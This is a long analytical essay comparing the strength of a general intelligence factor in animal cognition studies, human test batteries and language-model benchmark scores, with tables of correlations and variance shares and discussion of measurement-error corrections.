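In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, the monkeys had to reach around a transparent barrier for a piece of breakfast cereal, and in another they had to grab a swinging raisin. A third, called A-not-B, tested whether a monkey would look behind the correct screen after finding food behind a different one five times in a row.

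The researchers ranked the monkeys on each task and fitted a model with a single general factor. The tasks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.25 for the raisin task to 0.54 for A-not-B. The paper doesn't report how much of the variance the factor explains, but the average squared loading is 13 percent, compared with 38 percent for children on the WISC-IV. The loadings imply a mean correlation between tasks of about 0.12.

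Banerjee and colleagues stress that every loading was positive and that none of the intervals around them included zero. This is weak evidence, because their model calculates each loading as the square root of a proportion of variance, which can't be negative. In a more informative test, they used each monkey's estimated general ability to predict which of two monkeys had done better on a given task, and were right 64.5 percent of the time. When they repeated this with random scores 10,000 times, only 2.4 percent of the runs did better. The tamarins therefore probably had a weak general factor.

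The evidence on chimpanzees is mixed. According to Amici and colleagues, Herrmann and colleagues (2010) tested chimpanzees in 15 physical and social domains and found that a single factor could not account for their scores. One factor covered the spatial tasks, a second covered two physical and two social domains, and the remaining domains belonged to neither. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) tested 99 chimpanzees, and Woodley of Menie and colleagues put the general factor's share of the variance in that sample at 19.2 percent. If that figure is for a first component from ten to fifteen tasks, the mean correlation between tasks was 0.10 to 0.13, about the same as in the tamarins.

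### Comparisons between primate species

Amici and colleagues (2012) compared differences between species with differences between individuals. Their data covered 99 animals from seven species, namely chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and macaques. There were 17 tasks in four domains:

- Inhibition tasks required an animal to hold back an obvious but wrong response.
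- Memory tasks required it to remember where food was hidden, for either 30 seconds or 30 minutes.
- Transposition tasks required it to follow food under cups that changed places.
- Support tasks required it to pull the cloth or string that would bring the food closer.

The researchers then estimated that 17 percent of the variance came from a species' tendency to do well or badly in all four domains, which they treat as the general factor. Another 17 percent came from species being better in some domains than in others. Orangutans, for example, did especially well at inhibition, and spider monkeys at support. The remaining 66 percent was error. Individual differences, when added to the model, explained less than 4 percent, so an animal that beat others of its species on one task was hardly more likely to do so on another.

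The small individual effect doesn't rule out a general factor within these species. The study tested only five bonobos and eight gorillas, and on many tasks each animal had just one to three trials. Different people also tested different species, so some of the species differences could be due to the experimenters. Amici and colleagues checked this by reanalysing three monkey species that the same person tested. The differences between domains shrank only slightly, from 17 to 13 percent.

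A general factor explains much more of the variance in studies that compare averages for whole species or genera. Amici and colleagues describe a study by Reader and colleagues (2011) that compared 62 primate species on social learning, innovation, tool use, extractive foraging and tactical deception. A single factor explained over 65 percent of the variance. With five measures, this corresponds to a mean correlation of about 0.56, which is higher than in people. But this factor describes differences between species, not between individual animals.

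Averaging alone can increase such figures. When Amici and colleagues replaced the individual scores in their own data with species averages, the general species effect rose from 17 to 24 percent and the domain-specific effect from 17 to 32 percent, because the averages contained less error.

A comparison of 24 primate genera by Deaner and colleagues gave a still higher figure, 85 percent. Amici and colleagues call this a share of variance, but Banerjee and colleagues, who used the same kind of model, describe it as how often the general factor correctly predicted which of two genera would do better. If Banerjee and colleagues are right, the figure can be compared with the tamarins' 64.5 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

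### Birds and dogs

Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on four touchscreen tasks. The birds learned which pictures of food and animals went together, and which of two coloured circles earned food, a rule that kept reversing. They also had to remember a colour for up to eight seconds and peck a target quickly. The memory task produced two scores, for accuracy and for how fast the memory faded.

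With all five scores, the first two components explained 36 and 32 percent of the variance, and each had at least one negative loading. The researchers then left out reaction time, because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. The first component then explained 44 percent of the variance with memory scores from the middle of training and 45 percent with scores from the end, and all its loadings were positive.

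Flaim and Blaisdell see this as evidence of a factor similar to g. But removing a task that fits badly usually strengthens the first component, and 45 percent is also the threshold Krakauer found when he shuffled the scores of 22 test-takers on four tests. The picture-matching task loaded only weakly on the factor, at 0.25 and 0.16. The pigeons' results are therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

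The first factor explained 64.6 percent of the variance in 46 wild Australian magpies, the highest share in any single species. That figure is not settled for the species, because *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* found almost no correlation among four tasks in 36 magpies. One of the researchers on that paper, Benjamin Ashton, had led an earlier magpie study that reported a general factor. The later battery included a social task, which may explain part of the difference.

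Other bird samples are even smaller. The first factor explained 27.5 percent of the variance in 20 satin bowerbirds and 44.1 percent in 11 spotted bowerbirds. Woodley of Menie and colleagues call the spotted bowerbird result "apparently adequate", but shuffled scores from 11 birds could probably produce a component of that size. They also list song sparrows, with 38.5 percent. Flaim and Blaisdell treat this species as an exception among birds, because its scores produced two factors and some tasks did not load on the first. A first component always explains some of the variance, so a list of these percentages can include species without a general factor.

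The share was 17 percent in a sample of 65 dogs. A more recent study, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, found a common factor above several narrower abilities, much as in Carroll's model of human intelligence. The researchers call this factor only a "statistical construct" until further work shows what it measures. As a first step, they tested whether it was related to dogs' tendency to explore and their interest in new things.

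### The animal results in one table

The last column gives the mean correlation between tasks. It is based on the study's published correlations or loadings where these are available. Otherwise it is estimated with the share formula, which tends to give values that are too high.

| Species | Unit tested | Number tested | Tasks or scores | Method | Share of variance | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
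| Laboratory mice, first Matzel study | Individuals | 56 | 5 | Factor analysis | 38% | about 0.23 |
| Laboratory mice, two later groups | Individuals | 30 and 30 | 5 | First component | 41% and 42% | 0.26 and 0.28 |
| Laboratory mice, 2018 | Individuals | 98 | 4 | Common factor | 31% | 0.23 |
| Laboratory mice, 2018 | Individuals | 32 | 4 | First component | 43% | 0.23 |
| Laboratory mice, pooled | Individuals | 1,144 | Varies | Mixed | 27% | – |
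| Wild striped mice | Individuals | 143 | 6 | First component | 20.4% | about 0.04 |
| Cotton-top tamarins | Individuals | 22 | 11 | Common factor | 13% | 0.12 |
| Chimpanzees | Individuals | 99 | – | First factor | 19.2% | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Seven primate species | Individuals and species | 99 | 17 | Variance model | 17% (species), under 4% (individuals) | – |
| Primates | Species | 62 | 5 | Single factor | over 65% | about 0.56 |
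| Pigeons, all scores | Individuals | 22 | 5 | First component | 36% | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | Individuals | 22 | 4 | First component | 44% to 45% | 0.22 |
| Magpies, earlier sample | Individuals | 46 | – | First factor | 64.6% | – |
| Magpies, later sample | Individuals | 36 | 4 | First component | 41.4% | 0.09 |
| Pied babblers | Individuals | 38 | 3 | First component | 59.5% | 0.36 |
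| Satin bowerbirds | Individuals | 20 | – | First factor | 27.5% | – |
| Spotted bowerbirds | Individuals | 11 | – | First factor | 44.1% | – |
| Song sparrows | Individuals | 41 | – | First factor | 38.5% | – |
| Dogs | Individuals | 65 | – | First factor | 17% | – |
| Guppies | Individuals | 80 | 3 | First factor | 57% | about 0.36 |
| Cleaner fish | Individuals | 69 | 3 | First component | 38.5% | −0.05 |
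| Cleaner fish, reanalysis | Individuals | 69 | 3 | Equal weights | 29.9% | −0.05 |
| Cleaner fish, reanalysis | Individuals | 69 | 4 | Equal weights | 19.3% | about −0.08 |

In the two columns on the right, several of the shares are in or above the human range, but no mean correlation within a species reaches the human value of about 0.4. The highest correlations, for babblers and guppies, come from batteries of only three tasks. The first group of mice and the cleaner fish have almost the same share, 38 and 38.5 percent, although the tasks correlated in the mice and did not in the fish.

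### A mean correlation of 0.185 or a factor of 30 percent

*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, a meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.185, with a 95 percent interval from 0.087 to 0.287. The paper calls this "relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals". The interval excludes zero, however, and the correlations were significantly positive in all four mammal species and in five of the seven bird species.

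Woodley of Menie and colleagues dispute this use of the average. They argue that animal scores contain a lot of measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. They prefer to compare the share of variance that a general factor explains. They obtained an average share of about 30 percent across 12 species, using data that Poirier and colleagues published with their paper, plus a study of guppies.

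Measurement error lowers the correlations between tasks, but this is not a reason to use the first component's share of variance instead. That share is calculated from the same correlations, so error lowers it too. It also depends on the number of tasks, which varied between the pooled studies.

The two results hardly conflict. If seven tasks had a mean correlation of 0.185, the first component would explain 30 percent of the variance. We would expect a factor of about that size from the weak correlations in the meta-analysis, so finding one isn't evidence that those correlations are misleadingly low. In people, seven tests with a mean correlation of 0.4 would have a first component that explains 49 percent.

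Neither average describes a typical animal. Mice make up 72 percent of the 1,595 animals in the 30 percent average, and the shares for single species range from 17 percent in dogs to 64.6 percent in magpies. Differences in tasks and small samples could account for much of that range. The interval around the 0.185 average is also wide. With five tasks, the first component would explain 27 percent of the variance at the lower end of the interval and 43 percent at the upper end, which is the top of the range for Matzel's mice.

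### The cleaner fish

Cleaner fish live on coral reefs and eat parasites off larger fish. *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish* (Aellen, Burkart and Bshary, 2022) used them to test whether a general factor appears in all brains. For their body size, fish have brains about ten times smaller than those of mammals and birds. They should still have a general factor if it is a by-product of how all brains work, but may not if it requires a large brain that combines different abilities.

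The researchers caught 80 female fish at two sites on the Great Barrier Reef and obtained complete data for 69. The fish had to relearn which of two coloured plates hid food, swim around a transparent barrier, and choose whichever plate showed more black squares. The correlations between the three tasks were 0.03, −0.14 and −0.05, and none was significant. The first component explained 38.5 percent of the variance, but the counting task loaded negatively on it.

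A fourth task tested self-control in a more natural setting. The fish preferred prawn to flakes but had to eat the flakes first, because the plate disappeared as soon as they took a piece of prawn. Success on this task correlated at −0.28 with performance on the barrier task, which also tests self-control. Aellen and colleagues describe the correlation as significant, although its p-value of 0.018 is above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that they had set to allow for multiple tests.

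Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed the data and reported a general factor after all. They averaged each fish's ranks across the tasks, giving each task equal weight rather than estimating the weights from the data, and then correlated each task with this average. All the correlations were positive. The mean squared correlation, which serves as the factor's share of the variance, was 29.9 percent for the original three tasks and 19.3 percent for all four.

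This method can't show that the tasks have anything in common, because each task is part of the average. Suppose three tasks are unrelated. Each contributes a third of the variance in their average and so correlates with it at √(1/3), or 0.58. Squaring that gives a "general factor" that explains 33 percent of the variance, with positive loadings for all three tasks. For four unrelated tasks, the figure is 25 percent. A loading would be negative only if a task's correlations with the others added up to less than −1.

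The reported 29.9 and 19.3 percent are both below these baselines. When all tasks correlate equally, this method gives the same share as the first component, so the formula can be solved for the mean correlation, which is −0.05 for three tasks and −0.08 for four. The reanalysis supports the original finding that better performance on one task is not associated with better performance on the others.

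Woodley of Menie and colleagues themselves advise caution because both factors explain less variance than a single task does. They also found that the share for four tasks did not differ significantly from the average for the 12 other species. But that comparison counts all of the 19.3 percent as shared variance, even though unrelated tasks would have produced a higher figure.

A better point in their favour is that the fish differed little in their counting scores, which makes any correlation with that task harder to detect. Even so, with 69 fish, the average of the three correlations has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so the true mean on these tasks is unlikely to be as high as the 0.185 for animals in general.

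The result may not apply to fish in general. Woodley of Menie and colleagues cite Prentice and colleagues' study of 80 Trinidadian guppies, in which a general factor explained 57 percent of the variance across three learning tasks. This suggests a mean correlation of about 0.36 between tasks, close to the human value, though all three tasks tested learning, a narrower range than a human battery covers.

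Amici and colleagues cite a study that found a positive association between honeybees' performances in different cognitive domains. A percentage based on three tasks and 20 or 30 bees would need the same scrutiny as the fish results.

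## General factors in language model scores

Language models are easier to test than mice or fish. They need no training on each task and do not tire, and public leaderboards list scores for hundreds of them on the same benchmarks. Most samples and test batteries are therefore larger than in animal research. However, researchers have again calculated the general factor's strength in different ways, so the published figures, which range from 65 to 90 percent, partly reflect the method used.

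### The first comparison with people and animals

Ilić (2023) started the comparison in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*. He used the scores of all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face. The models had between 1 million and 180 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The battery began with 60 subtests, 57 of them from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in subjects such as virology, marketing and world religions. The other three were benchmarks including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Most questions had four possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about 25 percent right. Ilić kept a subtest only if at least 80 percent of the models scored 26 percent or more. He reports that this left 22 subtests, but his results table lists 23.

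This rule was reasonable, because scores from guessing are mostly noise. But noise also lowers correlations, so dropping the hardest subtests probably raised the mean correlation, which was 0.84 among the remaining subtests. The general factor accounted for 85 percent of the variance. Most loadings were above 0.9. The lowest were 0.57 for TruthfulQA and 0.74 for college mathematics, on which the average model scored only 31 percent.

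Ilić then repeated the analysis with 88 models from the leaderboard of GLUE, an older set of ten language tests. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. The results were the same, with a mean correlation of 0.84 and a general factor that accounted for 85 percent of the variance.

He also checked whether the factor depended on the choice of subtests. He drew 20 at random, split them into two batteries of ten, and correlated the models' general factor scores between the two batteries. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.99. This result adds less evidence than it seems to, for the reason Wilks gave in 1938. If all the subtests correlate with each other at 0.84, the total scores on two batteries of ten will correlate at 10 × 0.84 / (1 + 9 × 0.84), or 0.98, whatever causes the correlations.

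Ilić found that the general factor explained 85 percent of the variance in language models, and compared this with 40 percent in people, about 35 percent in mice, 47 percent in primates and 44 percent in bowerbirds. The comparison with people holds up well. He used common factor analysis and gives average loadings of 0.92 for language models and 0.6 for people. Squaring these gives 85 percent for language models and 36 percent for people on the same measure.

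The animal figures are less comparable. The 47 percent figure describes differences between 62 primate species, not between individual animals. Amici and colleagues put the same study's figure at over 65 percent. The bowerbird result came from only 11 birds.

### Ilić and Gignac's 591 models

Ilić's next study, with the psychologist Gilles Gignac, addressed a weakness of the first. Leaderboards contain many near-copies, such as versions of one model with a little extra training, and including them all is like counting the same test-taker several times. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and tried three ways of removing near-copies. The strictest left 591 models, which they regard as roughly the distinct models available in the first half of 2024.

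Ilić's later study used 12 tests to represent four group factors from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73. The mean was 0.84 in Ilić's first study, but both the tests and the models had changed, so the difference can't be attributed to either change alone.

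The researchers expected a hierarchy like Carroll's, in which the general factor influences the tests through the four group factors. This model failed, so they replaced it with the bifactor model, in which the general factor influences each test directly. They found only one group factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing.

The two abilities are hard to separate in people too. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91. A mathematics test of algebra and statistics questions had the highest loading on the general factor. Arithmetic is also among the best indicators of g in several human batteries.

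With 65.6 percent of the variance and an omega hierarchical of 0.94, this general factor is stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons:

- The tests were very reliable. Their median reliability was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the adult Wechsler subtests according to the test's manual, and perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Mood, fatigue and lapses of attention affect people's scores but not those of models.
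- Models process all text in the same way, whatever its subject.
- The tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and longer tests are more reliable. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation was 0.63.
- The tests were less varied than a full human battery. None of them tested spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed.

The second reason largely repeats the first, since Ilić and Gignac argue that uniform processing makes performance more consistent. The fourth is a more serious limitation, which is why they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence". They note, however, that the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60. Language models would therefore have a stronger general factor than humans even if the humans took only verbal tests, although the gap would be about half as wide.

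### Why 66 percent and 76 percent are both correct

The first principal component of the same 591 models' scores explains about 76 percent of the variance, ten percentage points more than the published general factor. Most of the difference comes from the group factor.

A single common factor, with no group factors, would account for about 73 or 74 percent of the variance. With as many as 12 tests, leaving out the variance specific to each test therefore lowers the figure by only two or three percentage points.

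The group factor accounts for the other eight points or so. The knowledge and reading tests correlate with one another more strongly than the general factor alone would predict. A first component or a single common factor includes part of that extra correlation, whereas the bifactor model assigns it to the group factor.

Either figure can be compared with a human figure obtained by the same method. The gap between language models and the WISC-IV children is just under 30 points on both measures, but comparing the models' first component with the children's general factor would widen it to 38 points.

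### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The models in these two studies are well behind today's best, and recent models score near the maximum on many of the older benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) repeated the analysis on 156 newer models, using their scores on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents, following instructions, and multi-step work with software tools.

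Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance. The highest loading was 0.94, for a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond. The lowest was 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions designed to be hard for frontier models.

The general factor was about equally strong in two samples of models from different years, tested on different batteries. Haznitrama and colleagues' figure of 75 percent comes from fitting a single common factor with no group factors, so the matching figure for the 2024 data is 73 or 74 percent, rather than 66. The mean correlations are also very close, at about 0.75 for Haznitrama and colleagues (calculated by multiplying the published loadings for each pair of benchmarks) and 0.73 for the 2024 data.

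Haznitrama and colleagues see this as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which appear to measure the same thing. They therefore adapted three tests that psychologists use to assess specific mental functions:

- In Raven's matrices, the model works out which item completes a pattern.
- In a spatial memory task, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones.
- In a card-sorting task, it has to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning.

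Ten models took all three tests. Their average score correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to these tasks as a group. The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of 0.09, but with only ten models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

Other recent studies also found strong general factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports the lowest mean correlation among them, 0.64 across 19 reasoning tasks. Krakauer reports a mean of 0.82 for eight benchmarks, with individual correlations from 0.42 to 0.96. The most recent result is from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed a leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Across 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks,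 the mean correlation was 0.79 and the first component explained 79.4 percent of the variance.

Kearns and Zhu averaged rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores. Using ranks makes little difference in Zhu's data, though it could matter because benchmark scores flatten out as models approach the maximum. The first component explains 79.4 percent of the variance across 12 benchmarks, which corresponds to an ordinary mean correlation of about 0.78, compared with 0.79 for ranks.

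The research group Epoch AI has data from a wider range of benchmarks. Its *benchmark correlations* cover 17 benchmarks and have a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. This modest drop suggests that the high averages do not come mainly from clusters of similar tests. However, according to Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, correlations are higher when the models come from widely separated years, because newer models do better on almost everything.

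Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* combines 39 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. This score predicts the model's results on the separate benchmarks well. If the benchmarks were largely unrelated, the predictions would often be far off.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first component explains almost 70 percent of the variance in WILD, a dataset of model responses. Up to three components explain more variance than they would in random data. Studies differ more on the number of smaller factors than on whether a large first factor exists. Zhu and Kearns both used parallel analysis, but Zhu found one factor and Kearns kept five.

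### How much the choice of tasks matters in animals

Language model researchers have found a strong general factor in almost every battery of tasks they have tried. Results for animals depend much more on the choice of tasks. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* tested 31 birds on nine tasks and analysed all 84 possible batteries of six. Only 14 of these batteries had a significant single factor under parallel analysis.

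In those 14 batteries, the factor typically explained 28 to 35 percent of the variance, which the paper calls similar to values from people, other primates and mice. If these are first-component shares, however, they imply a mean correlation of only about 0.14 to 0.22 among the six tasks in a battery. That is close to the pooled animal average of 0.185, and it comes from the minority of batteries that produced a factor. A researcher who had used only one of the 14 could have reported a general factor without knowing that most other selections from the same nine tasks would not have produced one.

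Flaim and Blaisdell report that the first component explains 38 to 43 percent of the variance in the scores of Matzel's mice, but this figure also comes from a short battery, with only five tasks. With 12 tasks and the same mean correlation, the first component would explain only about 29 to 35 percent, less than half the share that Zhu found for language models on 12 benchmarks.

### Models, people and animals side by side

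The table below has a separate column for each measure. Values marked "about" are calculated from published correlations, loadings or shares. An asterisk marks a rank correlation. A dagger marks a general factor share from a model that also includes group factors, and the two figures with daggers are comparable only with each other. A double dagger marks a figure that is not comparable with the rest of its column.

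| Test-takers | Source | Number tested | Tests | Mean correlation | First component's share | General factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, Open LLM Leaderboard | Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84* | about 86% | 85% |
| Language models, GLUE | Ilić | 88 | 10 | 0.84* | about 86% | 85% |
| Language models, 2024 | Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | about 76% | 66%† |
| Language models, reasoning tasks | Kearns | – | 19 | 0.64* | – | 72%‡ |
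| Language models, 2019 to 2025 | Krakauer | up to 39 | 8 | 0.82 | 90%‡ | – |
| Language models, Artificial Analysis | Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 | about 77% | 75% |
| Language models, July 2026 | Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79* | 79% | – |
| American children, WISC-IV | Deary and colleagues | over 2,000 | 10 | about 0.41 | about 47% | 38%† |
| People in 31 non-Western countries | Warne and Burningham | 52,340 | Varies | about 0.35 to 0.40 | 46% | – |
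| Laboratory mice, two groups | Kolata and colleagues | 30 and 30 | 5 | about 0.26 and 0.28 | 41% and 42%‡ | – |
| Pied babblers | *General cognitive performance declines with female age* | 38 | 3 | 0.36* | 59.5%‡ | – |
| Animals, pooled | Poirier and colleagues | – | Pairs of tasks | 0.185 | – | – |

Kearns's 72 percent has a double dagger because it is a share of common variance. The other double daggers mark first components from batteries of five tests or fewer. Krakauer's 90 percent, for instance, comes from 19 models on five benchmarks, not the eight used for his mean correlation.

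The mean correlation is the only measure available for every row. It ranges from 0.64 to 0.84 for language models, is about 0.4 for humans taking varied test batteries, and averages 0.185 for animals. The animal average could be as high as 0.287, which is still below the human value.

The differences between some individual batteries are smaller than the differences between these averages. Kearns cites a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found a mean correlation of 0.56 for language models, about the same as for the verbal Wechsler tests. The mean correlation for the babblers is nearly as high as for the children. But in typical batteries, the mean correlation is about 0.35 higher for language models than for people, and about 0.2 higher for people than in the pooled animal data.

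## How measurement error and the range of tasks affect the comparison

The average correlation between tests is 0.73 for the language models Ilić and Gignac studied, 0.4 to 0.475 for people and 0.185 for animals. Part of these differences could come from the tests, because random error lowers correlations and a narrow range of tasks raises them.

### Correcting a correlation for error

Suppose each test score is a true score plus random error, and the errors on different tests are unrelated. The errors then increase the variance of each test without making the tests vary together any more, so the correlation shrinks. Spearman showed in 1904 how to undo this:

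corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.75, a quarter of the variance in each is error. A true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.60, and dividing 0.60 by √(0.75 × 0.75) gives 0.80 again.

The median reliability of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests is 0.97, so correcting for measurement error raises the mean correlation for models only from 0.73 to 0.75. The same correction raises the human mean correlation from 0.475 to about 0.61, assuming reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.80, which Ilić and Gignac consider realistic for the adult Wechsler subtests. The gap between models and people falls from about 0.25 to 0.14.

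That is close to the largest effect the correction can have. Using the average reliability of 0.88 from the Wechsler manual would raise the human figure only to 0.54. Even with the lower reliabilities, the correction would raise an uncorrected value of 0.4 only to 0.52.

The median also doesn't reflect the lower reliabilities of four language model tests, which are between 0.72 and 0.87. Correcting each of the 66 correlations for the reliabilities of its own two tests gives a mean of about 0.80 rather than 0.75. This is probably a little too high, because six of the corrected correlations exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Four of the six involve the test of miscellaneous knowledge, whose stated reliability of 0.87 must be too low.

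In a battery of twelve tests, a corrected mean correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a first component that explains 77 percent of the variance. The human figures of 0.52 and 0.61 correspond to 56 and 64 percent.

### Short tests with ordinary reliability

Comparing tests of similar reliability avoids the correction. The six shortest tests in the language model battery have between 29 and 53 questions and an average reliability of 0.87, close to the 0.88 in the Wechsler manual. Ilić and Gignac report that these six tests still correlate at 0.63. This is 0.15 to 0.23 above the human figure, so reliability can't explain the whole gap. Similar content still raises the models' correlation somewhat, because four of the six tests cover mathematics and the other two cover history.

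Even some of the short tests are reliable. The European history test has only 44 questions but a reliability of 0.96. One reason is that the models' scores differ so much, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. For a model that knows about 60 percent of the answers, the random selection of 44 questions adds an error of only about 7 points. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that the better models were no more likely to answer correctly than the weaker ones. Test designers do this routinely, and it makes a test more consistent.

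### Errors that affect a whole test

These reliabilities measure internal consistency, which is how closely scores on the questions within a test correlate with one another. They don't reflect errors that affect the whole test at once, which can be very large in language model scores.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent because the software limited each answer to five tokens (word fragments), fewer than OpenAI's service would accept. Every request failed, and the model scored above zero only because the scoring program counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. When the researchers raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 percent.

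They then standardised the prompts, settings and scoring rules as far as they could. The models' new rankings correlated with the original ones at between −0.47 and 0.73, depending on the benchmark. If these correlations were reliabilities, most would be below the human range. But they come from only ten models and benchmarks with known faults, so they are weak evidence about well-run leaderboards.

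Errors of this kind can raise the correlations between tests as well as lower them. GPT-5.4's failure affected one benchmark, which lowered that benchmark's correlations with the others. Gemma-4 moved up on all eight benchmarks after the standardisation, which suggests that the original scoring had lowered its results on all of them. A model that often gives its answers in the wrong format will do badly on many tests at once, and this makes the tests correlate more strongly. Spearman's correction assumes that errors are unrelated, so it would treat the extra correlation as real and increase it further. The same can happen with people who are tired throughout a testing session, or with mice that are unusually hungry.

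Models' scores can also vary when nothing about the test changes, and on unfamiliar tasks they can be about as noisy as people's. In a spatial memory task that Haznitrama and colleagues presented as images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The spread across all ten models implies a reliability of about 0.75 for a single run of the easy version, while the researchers report 0.74 for people across all versions of the task.

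The general factor itself doesn't seem to come from such noise. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, repeatedly drawing different sets of questions and comparing six possible factor structures. A strong general factor appeared throughout, and the preferred structure combined it with a separate factor for each benchmark.

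Noise mattered more for the ranking of individual models. After the researchers controlled for it, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed there. None of the six structures could fully explain the correlations between some questions, so the errors on this leaderboard are not fully independent.

### How far error could raise the animal figure

For animals, the correction could be much larger. In *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues combined 44 studies of 25 species to estimate repeatability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between individuals. Some studies gave animals the same task at different times, and others gave them different tasks meant to test the same ability. The mean estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.28.

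If repeatability is used as the reliability in Spearman's formula, the result depends almost entirely on which value is right:

| Assumed reliability of animal tasks | Corrected mean correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.23 (impossible) |
| 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |

At a reliability of 0.28, the corrected correlation for animals is more than three times the observed 0.185 and slightly above the corrected human figure. A reliability of 0.36 would make the two corrected figures about equal. This supports Woodley of Menie and colleagues' argument that measurement error hides some of the general factor in animals.

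But the corrected values are too uncertain to replace the observed one. The estimates of repeatability and the average correlation come from different collections of studies, and repeatability varied with the type of measure and between published and unpublished results. Two tasks meant to test the same ability may disagree because they test different abilities, and the correction would then count a real difference as error. Animals also learn from being tested, so a second attempt isn't a true repeat of the first. The 0.185 also has a wide margin of error, and dividing by a small number widens it further.

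Even a simple task can give noisy measurements, as a study of pheasants shows. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, 111 birds learned which of two colours marked a well containing a mealworm. The researchers then switched the colours, so the birds had to relearn the rule. Each bird did this once with green and blue and once with yellow and pink.

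Learning speed on one version correlated with learning speed on the other at only 0.06, and relearning speed at 0.16, although the two versions should have ranked the birds in much the same way. Colour preferences may have contributed. Most birds' first choice was blue in one version, where it was wrong, and yellow in the other, where it was right. A bird with a strong liking for both colours would look like a slow learner in the first case and a fast learner in the second.

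### What the language model tests leave out

Ilić and Gignac's battery has no spatial, memory or speed tests, so it misses three of the roughly seven group factors that psychologists most often study. Researchers have no standard memory span test for language models. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the amount of text a model can take in at once might serve as a rough substitute, and that the time it needs to process a long text might measure speed.

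The battery also contains several near-duplicates. Its three composite tests of knowledge, covering law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts, correlate with one another at 0.98 to 0.99. The two history tests correlate at 0.97. In Hellaswag, a model chooses how a short scene continues, and in Winogrande, it chooses which noun completes a sentence. These two tests correlate at 0.95, although Ilić and Gignac classed one as reasoning and the other as reading.

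Keeping only one test from each of these clusters leaves eight tests: Hellaswag, European history, miscellaneous knowledge and five in mathematics. The mean of their 28 correlations is 0.65, compared with 0.73 for the full battery. The first component's share would fall from about 76 percent to around 70 percent.

Greater variety explains only part of this drop. Five of the eight remaining tests cover mathematics, and they include the two least reliable tests in the battery. The mathematics tests correlate with one another at only 0.64, slightly less than the average for the whole set. After correction for error, the mean correlation for the eight tests is 0.74, 0.06 below the corrected mean for all twelve. A battery with just one mathematics test (the word problems in GSM8K) alongside Hellaswag, European history and miscellaneous knowledge has a mean correlation of 0.76, so removing duplicates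 doesn't always weaken the general factor.

A bigger change would require tests of the missing abilities. Adding four such tests to the eight would lower the mean correlation to the human level of 0.4 only if the new tests correlated with the old ones, and with each other, at about 0.22 on average. Written tests have rarely correlated so weakly in language models, but tests that use images might.

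### Image tests and other unfamiliar tasks

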